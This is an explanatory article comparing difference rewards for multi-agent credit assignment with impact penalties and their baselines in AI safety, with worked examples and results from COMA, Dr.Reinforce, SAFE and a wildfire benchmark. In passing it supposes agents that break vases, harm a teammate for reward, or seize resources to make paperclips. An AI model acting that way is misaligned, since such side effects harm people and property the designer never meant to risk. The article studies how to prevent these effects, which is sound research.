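# Default actions in difference rewards and inaction baselines in AI impact measures

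## Two ways to measure what one agent changed

Difference rewards and impact measures both score how much one decision-making system has changed the world around it. A difference reward scores one member of a team by taking the team's result and subtracting the result the team would have had without that member's contribution. An impact measure compares the actual world with a reference world in which the system had less influence or none, and penalizes the system for the difference. Engineers working on teams of learning machines developed difference rewards around 1999. Impact measures came in the mid-2010s from AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing unintended harm. Both methods rely on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the system had behaved differently.

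### Agents, rewards and a broken vase

Most work on either method is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The program, together with any machine it controls, is called the agent. At each time step, the agent receives the state of its environment, a description of everything relevant, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and often chance, and the agent receives a number called its reward. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly a random one, that it uses to choose an action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

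Many models include a null action, called "noop" in the impact literature. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of accident risks in machine learning, describes a robot that must move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The broken vase is a side effect, which the textbook section *Social Impact* defines as "something unintended that happens as a consequence of an agent's action". *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) narrows the term to effects that would still occur if an oracle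 supplied the best possible policy for the reward as written. Better learning would not prevent side effects in this narrower sense, because they result from what the reward leaves out.

A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can penalize the robot for breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify every such disruption beforehand. A flat ban on irreversible change is too strict. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent under such a ban could never make an omelette, however large the reward, because that requires breaking eggs.

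That leaves the option of discouraging change in general, but then the designer has to separate the changes the robot caused from the rest. Rooms change by themselves, and other people and machines change them too. If the vase is broken after the robot crosses the room, the robot may have hit it, or a draught may have knocked it off its shelf. An agent penalized for every departure from the room's original state has a reason to resist all change, including what Amodei and colleagues call the natural evolution of the environment and the actions of other agents. They wanted to isolate "only changes attributable to the agent's intervention".

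The designer of a team also needs to know how much of an outcome is due to one agent, but for a different purpose. When ten robots produce one result, each robot needs feedback on its own part in it. In both settings, an agent's effect is measured as the actual outcome minus the outcome without that agent's influence. The second outcome can't be observed, so it has to be constructed, and there are several ways to do so.

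### Difference rewards: credit within a team

The team version comes from NASA's Ames Research Center. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, studied large groups of learning agents with little or no central control and a single score for the whole group's behaviour, the "world utility". They had in mind constellations of communication satellites, groups of planetary exploration vehicles and routers in a data network. A companion paper, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, describes the goal as setting up such a system so that its parts do not "work at cross purposes". The designer knows the group's score and must decide what reward each agent should learn from.

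Two obvious ways to reward agents in a group work badly. One is to reward each agent for its own success. In Wolpert and Tumer's example of road traffic, drivers who each pursue a fast trip produce the rush-hour jam, even if the group's score is the sum of how well each driver does. The other, known as a team game, gives every agent the group's score. No agent then has a reason to act against the group, but in a large system so many other processes affect the score that the effect of one agent's action is "swamped".

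Suppose several robots carry boxes, and each robot's reward is the number of boxes the group delivers. On Monday one robot delivers 4 boxes and its partners deliver 20. On Tuesday it delivers 6 and they deliver 13. The group's score falls from 24 to 19, so the robot gets a lower reward for better work. If we subtract what the partners would have delivered without it, 20 on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, its reward rises from 4 to 6. The subtraction also penalizes harm that a count of the robot's own boxes would miss. Suppose the robot delivered its 6 boxes on Tuesday by blocking a doorway, and its partners, making the same moves, would have delivered 21 without it. Its reward is then 19 − 21 = −2.

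Wolpert and Tumer named their version the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film, because the subtracted term resembles a world in which the agent "had never existed". Two years later, *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) added the aristocrat utility, which subtracts an average over the actions the agent might have taken.

The gain over the team game can be large. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari ran a packing problem with 20 items in which each agent chose the bin for one item and the group tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents that learned from the group's score used 7.84 bins on average, while agents that ran the same algorithm on a wonderful life utility used 3.32. With the wonderful life utility, 72% of runs came within one bin of the best value,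 while none of the team game runs did.

Difference rewards are still in use. Researchers now call the problem they address multi-agent credit assignment, and *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) tackles it by combining difference rewards with a standard family of learning algorithms. Game theorists call the same quantity an agent's marginal contribution, and *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) states this equivalence explicitly.

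### Impact measures: a charge for unrequested change

The safety version began with the worry that a simple goal, such as making paperclips, is harmless in a weak system but dangerous in a very capable one, which might seize the Earth's resources to make more of them. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposes that the system maximise U = u − μR, instead of listing everything it must not do. The term u is the score for the task, R measures how far the world differs from one in which nobody ever managed to turn the system on, and μ sets the weight of that difference. Because u has an upper limit and R does not, no number of paperclips could outweigh an arbitrarily large disturbance.

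Armstrong and Levinstein also saw the main difficulty, which is that everything an agent does or omits has some physical effect, and the effects compound. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election. The voter picks Alice over Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. Simply subtracting one outcome from the other would attribute the whole change of government to the choice of breakfast. They thought that such an effect should not count as high impact, since many minor events could have swung an election that close. An impact measure therefore needs both a reference world and a way to decide which differences from it matter.

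Amodei and colleagues brought the idea into mainstream machine learning in 2016 under the name "impact regularizer". According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for safety problems, most existing approaches compared the agent's world with one in which the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues then separated the choice of baseline, the state used for comparison, from the choice of deviation measure, the rule that turns the gap between the actual state and the baseline into a penalty. Earlier proposals had combined the two choices. Lindner and colleagues found that most proposals in the literature fit this structure.

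### The two forms side by side

| | Difference reward | Reward with an impact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| In words | Group's score minus counterfactual score | Task reward minus a weight times the deviation from a baseline |
| In symbols | G(s, a) − G(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)) | r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁) |
| What it compares | Two values of one score | Two states of the world |

On the left, G is the group's score, s is the state and a is the list of everyone's actions. a₋ᵢ is the list without agent i's action, and cᵢ is the default action that replaces agent i's real action in the subtracted term. Castellini and colleagues write the difference reward this way; the aristocrat utility uses an average instead of the single default. On the right, r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state after the agent's action aₜ, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same moment, d is the deviation measure and β is the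 weight. This is Krakovna and colleagues' notation.

In an impact measure, the baseline is a state of the world, but the word has an older meaning in reinforcement learning that is easy to confuse with this one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, uses it for a number subtracted from an agent's total reward to make learning less noisy, typically an estimate of the reward to expect from the current state.

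The weight β determines whether the robot avoids the vase but still breaks the eggs. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step, that the route through the vase takes 4 steps and the route around it 6, and that breaking the vase adds 5 in penalties over the trip. Without the penalty, the direct route scores 6 and the detour 4. The penalty lowers the direct route's score to 1, so the robot takes the detour. A cooking robot that gets 20 for an omelette will still break the eggs under the same penalty, since 15 is better than the 0 it gets for leaving them whole. If β were a fifth as large, the penalty for the vase would be only 1, and the direct route would win again, by 5 to 4. If β were five times as large, the penalty for the eggs would be 25, and the robot would leave them whole. The new position of the box also counts as a deviation, because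 d does not mark it as the intended result. This adds the same penalty to both routes, so it does not affect the choice between them, but it does make staying put more attractive.

The two subtractions are similar in form but have different purposes. A difference reward presupposes an existing score that captures what matters. It is meant to turn that score into a reward each agent can learn from, without changing which actions are good. Wolpert and Tumer call an agent's reward factored if, with the other agents' actions fixed, it ranks the agent's actions in the same order as the group's score does. A difference reward is factored as long as the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own action. It therefore omits whatever the group's score omits. If G counts only boxes, a delivery robot could smash every vase in the building without changing its reward, as long as the boxes kept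 arriving at the same rate.

An impact penalty is for cases where no such score exists. Lindner and colleagues divide the ideal reward into a part about the task, which designers can usually specify, and a part about how to treat the rest of the environment, which they mostly cannot. The penalty is a coarse approximation of the second part. The usual argument for penalising change, which Amodei and colleagues also give, is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better. That seems right for vases, but it is a claim about averages, and Lindner and colleagues stress that some impacts are neutral or even positive.

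A recent proposal shares features with both. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a "baseline value" as the value, under the designer's true preferences, of the future in which nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this is detrimental. The robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental by this definition, though Marklund and colleagues would probably not call it catastrophic. Their reference world is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's, but they use it to judge an agent's performance, not to train the agent. Like a difference reward, their method compares two values of the same score.

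### Four questions behind every subtraction

The designer of a difference reward or an impact penalty has to answer four questions, and the answers affect what the agent learns to do.

The comparison could replace the agent with nothing at all, a null action, or the agent's own usual behaviour. Doing nothing may be less neutral than it looks. Amodei and colleagues noted early on that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may be far from passive.

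The point at which the counterfactual branches off from the real history determines which of the agent's actions it leaves out. If it branches when the agent was switched on, it leaves out everything the agent did. If it branches one step ago, it leaves out only the latest action, so the consequences of all earlier actions appear in both the real and counterfactual worlds.

The two measures can differ in whether others react to the change. Castellini and colleagues hold the other agents' actions fixed when they replace one agent's action. In a world without the agent, however, people might behave quite differently. Armstrong and Levinstein remark, for example, that designers whose AI failed to start would probably try turning it on again.

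The last step is to turn the gap into a number. A signed difference rewards improvements and penalizes losses, a truncated difference penalizes only losses, and an absolute difference penalizes any change. Suppose a robot catches a vase that was already falling from its shelf, and intact vases count as valuable. The robot receives a reward under the signed rule, no penalty under the truncated rule, and a penalty under the absolute rule.

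## How difference rewards replace the missing agent

Researchers have replaced the agent's real action in the subtracted term of a difference reward with nothing, a fixed default, an average over the agent's possible actions and, most recently, an action drawn from the agent's past. If the other agents' actions are fixed, none of these choices changes which of the agent's actions earns the highest reward. They differ in how much noise they leave in the reward, which affects how quickly the agent learns and whether it learns at all.

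### A fixed default

With z for all agents' moves in one round, z₋ᵢ for the others' moves and c for a fixed default, the wonderful life utility of agent i is

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, c).

Wolpert and Tumer call c the clamping parameter, because the calculation fixes the agent's move at c whatever the agent did. They write a move as a vector, with a 1 for the option the agent took and a 0 for each of the others. An agent that takes the second of three options has the move (0, 1, 0). Clamping to the null vector changes this to (0, 0, 0), which in many problems amounts to removing the agent. Clamping to the all-ones vector gives (1, 1, 1), as if the agent had taken all three options. Clamping to the average action gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

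No agent can take a third of each option, and if the rules require exactly one option, no agent can take none or three either. The difference reward can still be calculated with these defaults because no agent has to carry them out, so the designer only needs a formula for G that accepts them. A designer who can measure G only by running a simulator must pick a default that the simulator can run.

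Every fixed c gives a factored reward. To prove it, let x and y be any two moves open to agent i while the others stay at z₋ᵢ:

Dᵢ(x) − Dᵢ(y) = [G(z₋ᵢ, x) − G(z₋ᵢ, c)] − [G(z₋ᵢ, y) − G(z₋ᵢ, c)]
= G(z₋ᵢ, x) − G(z₋ᵢ, y).

The default cancels when two of the agent's moves are compared, so the reward ranks those moves as the group's score does, and by the same margins. This is true even if the default is absurd or harmful, which will matter when we discuss side effects.

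Wolpert and Tumer's usual test was a variant of W. B. Arthur's El Farol bar problem, an economics puzzle about crowding. Each week every player picks one of seven nights to visit a bar. In one version, a night with y guests is worth φ(y) = y·exp(−y/3) to the group, which is highest at three guests, and G is the sum of these values over the seven nights. With the null default, a player's reward is the amount by which their presence changes the value of their chosen night. The fifth guest lowers a night's value from φ(4) = 1.054 to φ(5) = 0.944, and so receives a reward of −0.110.

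With 60 players, the best arrangement puts three guests on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh. Its total value is 6.62, compared with only 3.45 for an even spread. One of the rewards that Wolpert and Tumer tested in 1999 divides each night's value equally among its guests. Under that rule, a player on the packed night gets almost nothing and could get 0.264 by joining a night with three guests, although the move would lower the group's total by 0.049. Under the difference reward, the same player gets roughly 0 for staying and −0.049 for moving, and so has no reason to leave.

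### Clamping everything the agent influences

The formula above covers a single round, but the 1999 version of the wonderful life utility also covers moves that affect what other agents do later. Wolpert and Tumer described the system's history as a list with an entry for each agent at each moment, and G scores the entire list. An agent's effect set contains every entry that would change if the agent's state at the starting moment were different. The effect-set version clamps all of these entries, including other agents' entries.

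Suppose a delivery robot can save time on Monday by cutting across its partner's path, which damages the partner. The shortcut lets the robot deliver 5 boxes on Monday instead of 4. The partner still delivers 10 on Monday, but the damage cuts its Tuesday deliveries from 10 to 4, so the group's total falls from 24 to 19. If the designer clamps only the robot's Monday entry to zero, the partner's Tuesday deliveries appear in both the group's total and the subtracted term, so they cancel. The robot's reward is then 5 with the shortcut and 4 without it, which favors the shortcut even though the group delivers less. If the designer also clamps the partner's Tuesday entry to zero, the subtracted term is 10 in both cases, and the robot's reward is 9 with the shortcut and 14 without it.

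The clamped history is usually impossible. In the example, the partner delivers 10 boxes on Monday and then, for no reason, none on Tuesday. Wolpert and Tumer call clamping purely "fictional" and count this as a strength, because nobody has to work out how the partner would have behaved if the robot had kept clear. The designer needs only the actual history, the formula for G and the effect set. The reward is factored for the same reason as before. The agent cannot influence what remains in the clamped history, so that history's score does not depend on what the agent chose.

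In practice the designer has to guess the effect set. If the guess is too small, the agent can be rewarded for harm, as in the robot's case. A larger set than necessary keeps the reward factored but brings back noise. In the extreme, a designer who clamps every entry of every agent only subtracts a constant from the group's score, so the agent is back to learning from that score. Rough guesses can be good enough. In simulations of a data network, Wolpert and Tumer gave each router a reward based on a guessed effect set, and the network carried significantly more traffic than one whose routers always knew and used the shortest paths.

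### Noise from teammates

The two-line proof compares one agent's actions while holding the other agents' actions fixed. During learning, however, the other agents change their actions too, which adds noise to the agent's reward.

Wolpert and Tumer measure this problem with a quantity they call opacity. It is roughly how much an agent's reward changes when the other agents' moves change, divided by how much it changes when the agent's own move changes, averaged over likely situations. They score a move by the share of the agent's alternatives that would have done worse, and prove that high opacity limits the agent's average score. Low opacity is necessary for good choices but formally not sufficient.

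The group's score is factored, but in a large group it has very high opacity. Other factored rewards have less, though none removes the noise completely in every problem. Suppose two agents each choose a number, and the group's score is the product. A noise-free reward for one agent would depend only on that agent's number. But raising that number helps the group when the partner's number is positive and hurts it when the partner's is negative, so a reward that ignores the partner will sometimes favor a change that lowers the group's score. The practical aim is to find the least noisy factored reward.

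### The aristocrat utility

Every reward of the form G(z) − Γ(z₋ᵢ) is factored, where Γ is any function of the other agents' moves, because Γ cancels in the proof just as the fixed default did. Under approximations that Wolpert and Tumer regard as usually harmless, the Γ with the lowest opacity is the score to expect given what the others did:

Aᵢ(z) = G(z) − E[G(z₋ᵢ, x)], with x drawn from agent i's own policy.

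This is the aristocrat utility.

A simplified derivation, which uses variance in place of opacity, shows why the average is the right thing to subtract. The variance of the reward splits into two parts:

Var(G − Γ) = E[Var(G | z₋ᵢ)] + Var(E[G | z₋ᵢ] − Γ).

The first part comes from the agent's own choice among its moves, and Γ doesn't affect it. The second part measures how much the agent's average reward shifts when its teammates change their moves. The agent can't learn anything about its own move from that shift, which disappears when Γ equals E[G | z₋ᵢ] or differs from it by a constant.

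The aristocrat utility is difficult to use as a reward because its definition includes the agent's policy. To compute the average, the designer needs the probability of each of the agent's moves. Those probabilities change as the agent learns from the reward, so the reward no longer matches the aristocrat utility for the agent's new policy. Wolpert and Tumer call this a self-consistency problem.

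Subtracting the average score under the agent's current policy can mislead a learner that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move. Suppose the teammates' moves are fixed, and the agent's moves A, B and C give the group scores of 10, 9 and 0. Early on, the agent plays C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, so the average score is 1.9 and a trial of B earns 9 − 1.9 = 7.1. Later it plays B 80% of the time and the others 10% each, so the average is 8.2 and a trial of A earns 10 − 8.2 = 1.8. The agent now estimates 7.1 for B and 1.8 for A, although A is better. New trials of B would earn only 0.8 and would eventually correct the error, but by then the policy may have changed again. A fixed default avoids this problem because a given set of moves always earns the same reward.

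Wolpert and Tumer knew of ways to solve the problem, but they usually avoided it by returning to the wonderful life utility and setting c to the agent's average action. This replaces the average of G over the agent's moves with the value of G at the average move. The two are equal when G is linear in the agent's move, and close when G is smooth. In their experiments they simplified further by using one default for all agents, the average action under completely random choice. They expected this to approximate each agent's actual average better early in training than later, when agents have specialised.

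### Three clamps in the bar problem

The bar problem shows how much the clamp can matter. Wolpert and Tumer varied the number of nights each player attends per week from one to six, always with seven attendance patterns to choose from. A short calculation, derived here and not taken from their papers, gives an estimate of the noise under each clamp.

Suppose each player attends one night, and our player picks night d. Let mₖ be the change in G from adding one more player to night k, given where everyone else goes.

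- With the null clamp, the reward is m_d.
- With the all-ones clamp, the subtracted term puts the player in the bar on all seven nights. The chosen night cancels, and the reward is minus the sum of mₖ over the six nights the player skipped.
- With the average clamp, the subtracted term adds a seventh of a guest to each night. The reward is approximately m_d minus a seventh of the sum of all seven mₖ.

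If the mₖ vary independently, each with variance σ², these rewards have variances of σ², 6σ² and (36 + 6)/49 σ² = 0.86σ². The differences in reward between the player's options are the same under all three clamps, or nearly so for the average, so a larger variance makes learning harder. The same steps give the result for players who attend six nights and skip one.

| Clamp | Noise, one night attended | Noise, six nights attended |
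|---|---|---|
| Null | σ² | 6σ² |
| All ones | 6σ² | σ² |
| Average action | 0.86σ² | 0.86σ² |

The null clamp should therefore work well when players attend few nights, and the all-ones clamp when they attend many. The better clamp in each case is closer to what players typically do. The average clamp should work however many nights they attend.

The experiments broadly agree. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer gave 60 players each of the three clamped rewards in turn, and also the group's score as a shared reward. Each player estimated the reward for each of the seven patterns, giving more weight to recent weeks, and chose a pattern at random, favoring those with high estimates. A temperature setting controlled the strength of that preference.

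In results averaged over 20 runs, the average clamp did well however many nights players attended. As the number of nights rose, the null clamp's performance fell slightly, by less than the rough calculation suggests, while the shared reward's fell far more. The all-ones clamp did badly when players attended few nights but caught up with the average clamp at six nights, where the two defaults are almost the same. In the 2001 paper, Wolpert and Tumer repeated the comparison with 100 runs, extended it to 300 players, and again found the improvement they had predicted for the average clamp.

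The average clamp also worked over the widest range of temperatures and failed only when players chose almost at random, but it needs more information than the null clamp. When each player attends one night, the null clamp requires only the attendance on that player's night. The all-ones clamp requires attendance on the other six nights, and the average clamp and the shared reward require it for all seven. A designer who can't send every agent all seven attendance figures may prefer the null clamp, although it is slightly noisier.

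### COMA: averaging with a learned critic

By the 2010s, reinforcement learning had moved to large neural networks, and most tasks had no convenient formula for G. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) listed two obstacles to using difference rewards in such tasks: each agent needs its own extra simulation, and a suitable default action is hard to choose in many applications. Their method, COMA, avoids both by returning to the aristocrat utility.

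COMA trains a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward Q(s, a) after the agents take the joint action a in state s. An agent's learning signal is

Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b)),

where πᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i's policy gives to action b. This has the form of the aristocrat utility, with predicted future reward in place of the group's immediate score. The critic takes the other agents' actions as an input and returns a value for each of agent i's actions in one pass. For five agents with ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs instead of the 100,000 that a list of all joint actions would take.

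COMA escapes the self-consistency problem because it stores no estimate of the subtracted reward. It uses a policy gradient, a method that nudges the policy's parameters to make an action more likely in proportion to the signal that followed it. Let B be any subtracted term that does not depend on the agent's current action. Its average contribution to the update is minus

Σ_b πᵢ(b) · ∇log πᵢ(b) · B = B · ∇Σ_b πᵢ(b) = B · ∇1 = 0,

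where ∇ denotes the slope with respect to the policy's parameters. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the slope of their sum is zero. B may change as the policy changes, but at every moment it cancels on average. The same argument covers any fixed default. In a policy gradient, as in the bar problem, the choice of default affects the noise in the updates and leaves their average direction alone.

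Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit saw only its surroundings. COMA significantly outperformed other methods in the same family, and its best agents were competitive with controllers that saw the whole battlefield and commanded every unit.

### Dr.Reinforce: back to the reward itself

COMA removes the need to choose a default action but depends heavily on its critic. The subtraction needs accurate values for actions the agent rarely takes, on which the critic has little data. The critic also learns partly from its own earlier predictions, so its training targets keep changing.

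Castellini and colleagues therefore apply the aristocrat utility to the immediate reward instead of to Q, and sum the differences over the rest of the episode. Their algorithm, Dr.Reinforce, assumes the reward function is known. A variant, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a network to predict the reward, which is a curve-fitting problem with fixed targets. Dr.ReinforceR's first term is the reward the team actually received, and the network supplies only the subtracted average. By the cancellation above, errors in the network add noise but no bias. COMA takes both terms from its critic, so the critic's errors about the chosen action can push the policy in the wrong direction.

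Castellini and colleagues tried both versions on a 10 × 10 grid. In one task, rovers had to spread out over a set of landmarks, and in the other, predators had to stay close to randomly moving prey. With three rovers, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies. With larger teams, both fell short, but Dr.ReinforceR did better than COMA, and Dr.Reinforce with the exact reward kept learning well. In the predator task with five or eight agents, Dr.ReinforceR came close to the exact version, while COMA did worse than agents that learned independently with no credit assignment.

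COMA's critic generally predicted the true values less accurately than the reward network did. But the reward network's errors on the rover task increased with team size, mostly for state-action combinations that were rare in training. This probably explains why the learned version fell behind on that task while the exact version did not.

### Removing an agent from a team of language models

Literal removal is practical again with teams of language models, because an agent's contribution is often a piece of text that the designer can delete before rerunning the rest of the process. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) defines an agent's credit this way, as the change in the joint outcome when that agent is removed and the others stay fixed. It also requires that the counterfactual not depend on what the removed agent produced in the current run,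 which is the condition that made Γ cancel in the proof.

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that when the text so far fully determines the situation, a designer can restore that text and run the counterfactual, including everything that follows, instead of estimating it as COMA's critic does.

However, *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a problem with deletion. In the paper's system, several agents each report on one region of a medical image, and another agent combines their notes into a final report. Deleting one agent's notes gives the combining agent an incomplete input unlike those it normally works from. The change in quality then reflects both the value of the missing notes and the combining agent's ability to cope without them. The wonderful life utility with a null default avoids this problem in the bar example,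 because φ is a formula that works equally well for any number of guests. But when a trained network computes the subtracted term, an unusual default can make the result unreliable.

### A default from the agent's own experience

If networks are reliable only on familiar inputs, the default action should be a familiar one. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2027) presents a method, released in July 2026, that applies this idea to continuous actions, such as steering angles. COMA's sum over all actions is impossible in this setting. The designer could average over a random sample of angles, but the critic may have seen few of them in training.

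Huang's method, SAFE, keeps a memory of the actions each agent has taken and draws the default from it at random. Early in training, the memory holds exploratory actions. Later, it holds mostly the agent's habitual actions, so the default comes to resemble its typical behaviour. In one test with three cars, the most common default for two of them started near straight ahead and moved to a leftward angle as they learned to steer around obstacles. Unlike the aristocrat utility, which compares an agent with its current policy, SAFE compares it with a single sample from its past behaviour.

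In the tests, a group of closely spaced cars had to avoid oncoming vehicles on a simulated highway. The table gives collision rates after training for SAFE, COMA and QMIX, which builds the team's value from separate values for each agent.

| Controlled cars | Oncoming cars | SAFE | QMIX | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.9% | 4.8% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.7% | 75.9% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 8.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
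| 7 | 2 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 42.3% |

These gaps alone are weak evidence about defaults, because SAFE could steer finely while QMIX and COMA chose among five coarse commands such as "left lane" and "faster". Huang also notes that the other methods never converged on a good policy in the three larger scenarios, so the drop in COMA's collision rate with seven cars is an accident.

A second experiment, with three cars and two oncoming vehicles, better isolates the effect of the default action because every method could steer continuously. SAFE beat a version with a fixed default of zero, a version whose default was the mean of 32 remembered actions, a sampled form of COMA, and a shared critic with no subtraction. Averaging the critic's predictions over 30 to 100 remembered actions also did worse than using a single action.

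The result is hard to explain with Huang's theory. Huang proves that the sampled default introduces no bias because it does not depend on the agent's current action, but the same is true of a fixed zero and of an average over 100 samples. The method also uses a deterministic policy gradient, which follows the slope of the critic's prediction as the car's own steering angle changes. A subtracted term that does not contain this angle has a slope of zero, so it should drop out of every update, not just out of the average. The differences must come from something the proof leaves out. This could be the network that all the cars share, since changing it also alters the teammates' actions, or it could be chance, since each method had only three runs.

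### Exact replay against a learned critic

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, November 2026) provides the most direct comparison of exact and learned credit. It simulates a wildfire on a 64 × 64 grid with eight agents: four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with the same random events. To compute an agent's difference reward, it repeats one step without the water or firebreak that the agent placed and measures how much more burns.

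The two versions of a step need to share the same random draws. With separate draws, the variance of the reward was 934 times larger, and 46.9% of the values were negative even though suppression can't make the fire worse in this simulator.

Moghaddasi then trained teams with the same algorithm but different learning signals, eight runs for each. The burn score measures how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower is better.

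| Learning signal | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Team's reward, shared by all | 26.6% |
| Count of treated cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of matched runs. Teams trained on the critic's credit did slightly worse than teams trained on the shared reward, even after a repair that made it impossible for their policies to get stuck. Before the repair, half of those policies had stopped changing, which might have explained their poor score.

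Researchers usually judge critics by how well they predict the team's future reward, and the predictions of four critics that Moghaddasi examined explained more than 90% of its variation. Yet the credit these critics gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured by replaying each action to the end of the episode. One agent's choice usually changes the team's total only slightly, so a critic can predict the total almost correctly and still misestimate the difference between two actions. The critics also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before training.

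Moghaddasi also varied the default action in 256 sampled cases. One version removed only what the agent placed on the fire, another replaced the whole action with the same movement and no suppression, and the third made the agent stay where it was. In every case, all three gave exactly the same reward, probably because an agent's movement doesn't affect the fire within a single step.

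## How impact measures construct a world without the agent's influence

An impact measure also replaces the agent's behaviour with a default, but uses the default to work out a baseline state of the world instead of a score. Papers from 2018 and 2019 showed that the two most obvious baselines each give the agent a reason to do something its designer would not want. They also proposed a third baseline that avoided both problems in small tests.

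### Three baselines

Let sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the state the world would be in at time t if the agent had taken its first k actions and then done nothing. In this notation, which follows Krakovna and colleagues, the baselines are:

| Baseline | Formula | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′ₜ = s₀ | A record of the first state |
| Inaction | s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | A simulation of t steps of doing nothing, begun at s₀ |
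| Stepwise inaction | s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | A simulation of one step of doing nothing, begun at the previous state |

Suppose a robot starts work at 9:00 in a room where a candle is burning. At 9:30 it moves a vase, and at 10:00 it shuts a drawer. Just after 10:00, the starting-state baseline is the room at 9:00, with a tall candle, the vase in its old place and the drawer open. In the inaction baseline, the candle has burned for an hour, but the vase hasn't moved and the drawer is still open. The stepwise inaction baseline has the shorter candle and the vase in its new place, so it differs from the actual room only in that the drawer is open.

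*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) connects each baseline to an assumption about why the world suits people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged the world well. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange it well. The stepwise baseline assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people do when a robot moves their things.

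The difference between the first two assumptions can be large. Marklund and colleagues work through a toy grid in which people gradually move the state toward one they prefer. In their units, the future is worth about 7.8 with no agent, but would be worth about 4.1 if the world stayed in its starting state forever. A starting-state baseline therefore leaves out nearly half the value, which comes from what people go on to do.

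The inaction baseline is the hardest to compute. After a robot has worked for a month, the designer must predict how that month would have gone without it, including what people would have done in its place. The stepwise baseline requires predicting only one step, from a state that actually occurred. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of the environment for both baselines, and left methods that don't need one to later work.

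### From reversibility to attainable utility

The starting-state baseline comes from research on safe exploration, which asks how a machine can learn by trial and error without getting stuck or causing damage it can't undo. In many such methods, the agent avoids any action that would make it too hard to return to where it began. Krakovna and colleagues turn this rule into a deviation measure called unreachability:

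d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ).

R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. In the undiscounted version, it is the highest probability of eventually reaching y from x under any policy. In the discounted version, each step needed to reach y lowers it slightly, so the penalty also covers changes the agent could reverse with some effort.

The inaction baseline goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein, whose reference was a world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. They did not simulate a single such world. They imagined that the signal to start the AI passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then compare what it expects if the signal gets through with what it expects if the gas stops it. To keep trivial differences out, they describe the world by a huge number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the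 Shanghai stock exchange. One of their penalties is

R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|,

where V ranges over all combinations of values that these quantities could take. Nobody has to measure the quantities, because the AI works from its own predictions. But they thought that holding back a very powerful AI would take millions or billions of them.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested sealing the AI in a box so that people can't tell whether it is running. Its mere existence then doesn't change what they do, and any remaining difference between the two worlds comes from the AI's decisions.

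In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which fixes a flaw in unreachability. If the agent breaks one vase, it can never return to a state with that vase intact, so the undiscounted penalty is already at its maximum of 1. Breaking a hundred more costs nothing extra. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all states x:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′ₜ; x) − R(sₜ; x), 0),

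where |S| is the number of states.

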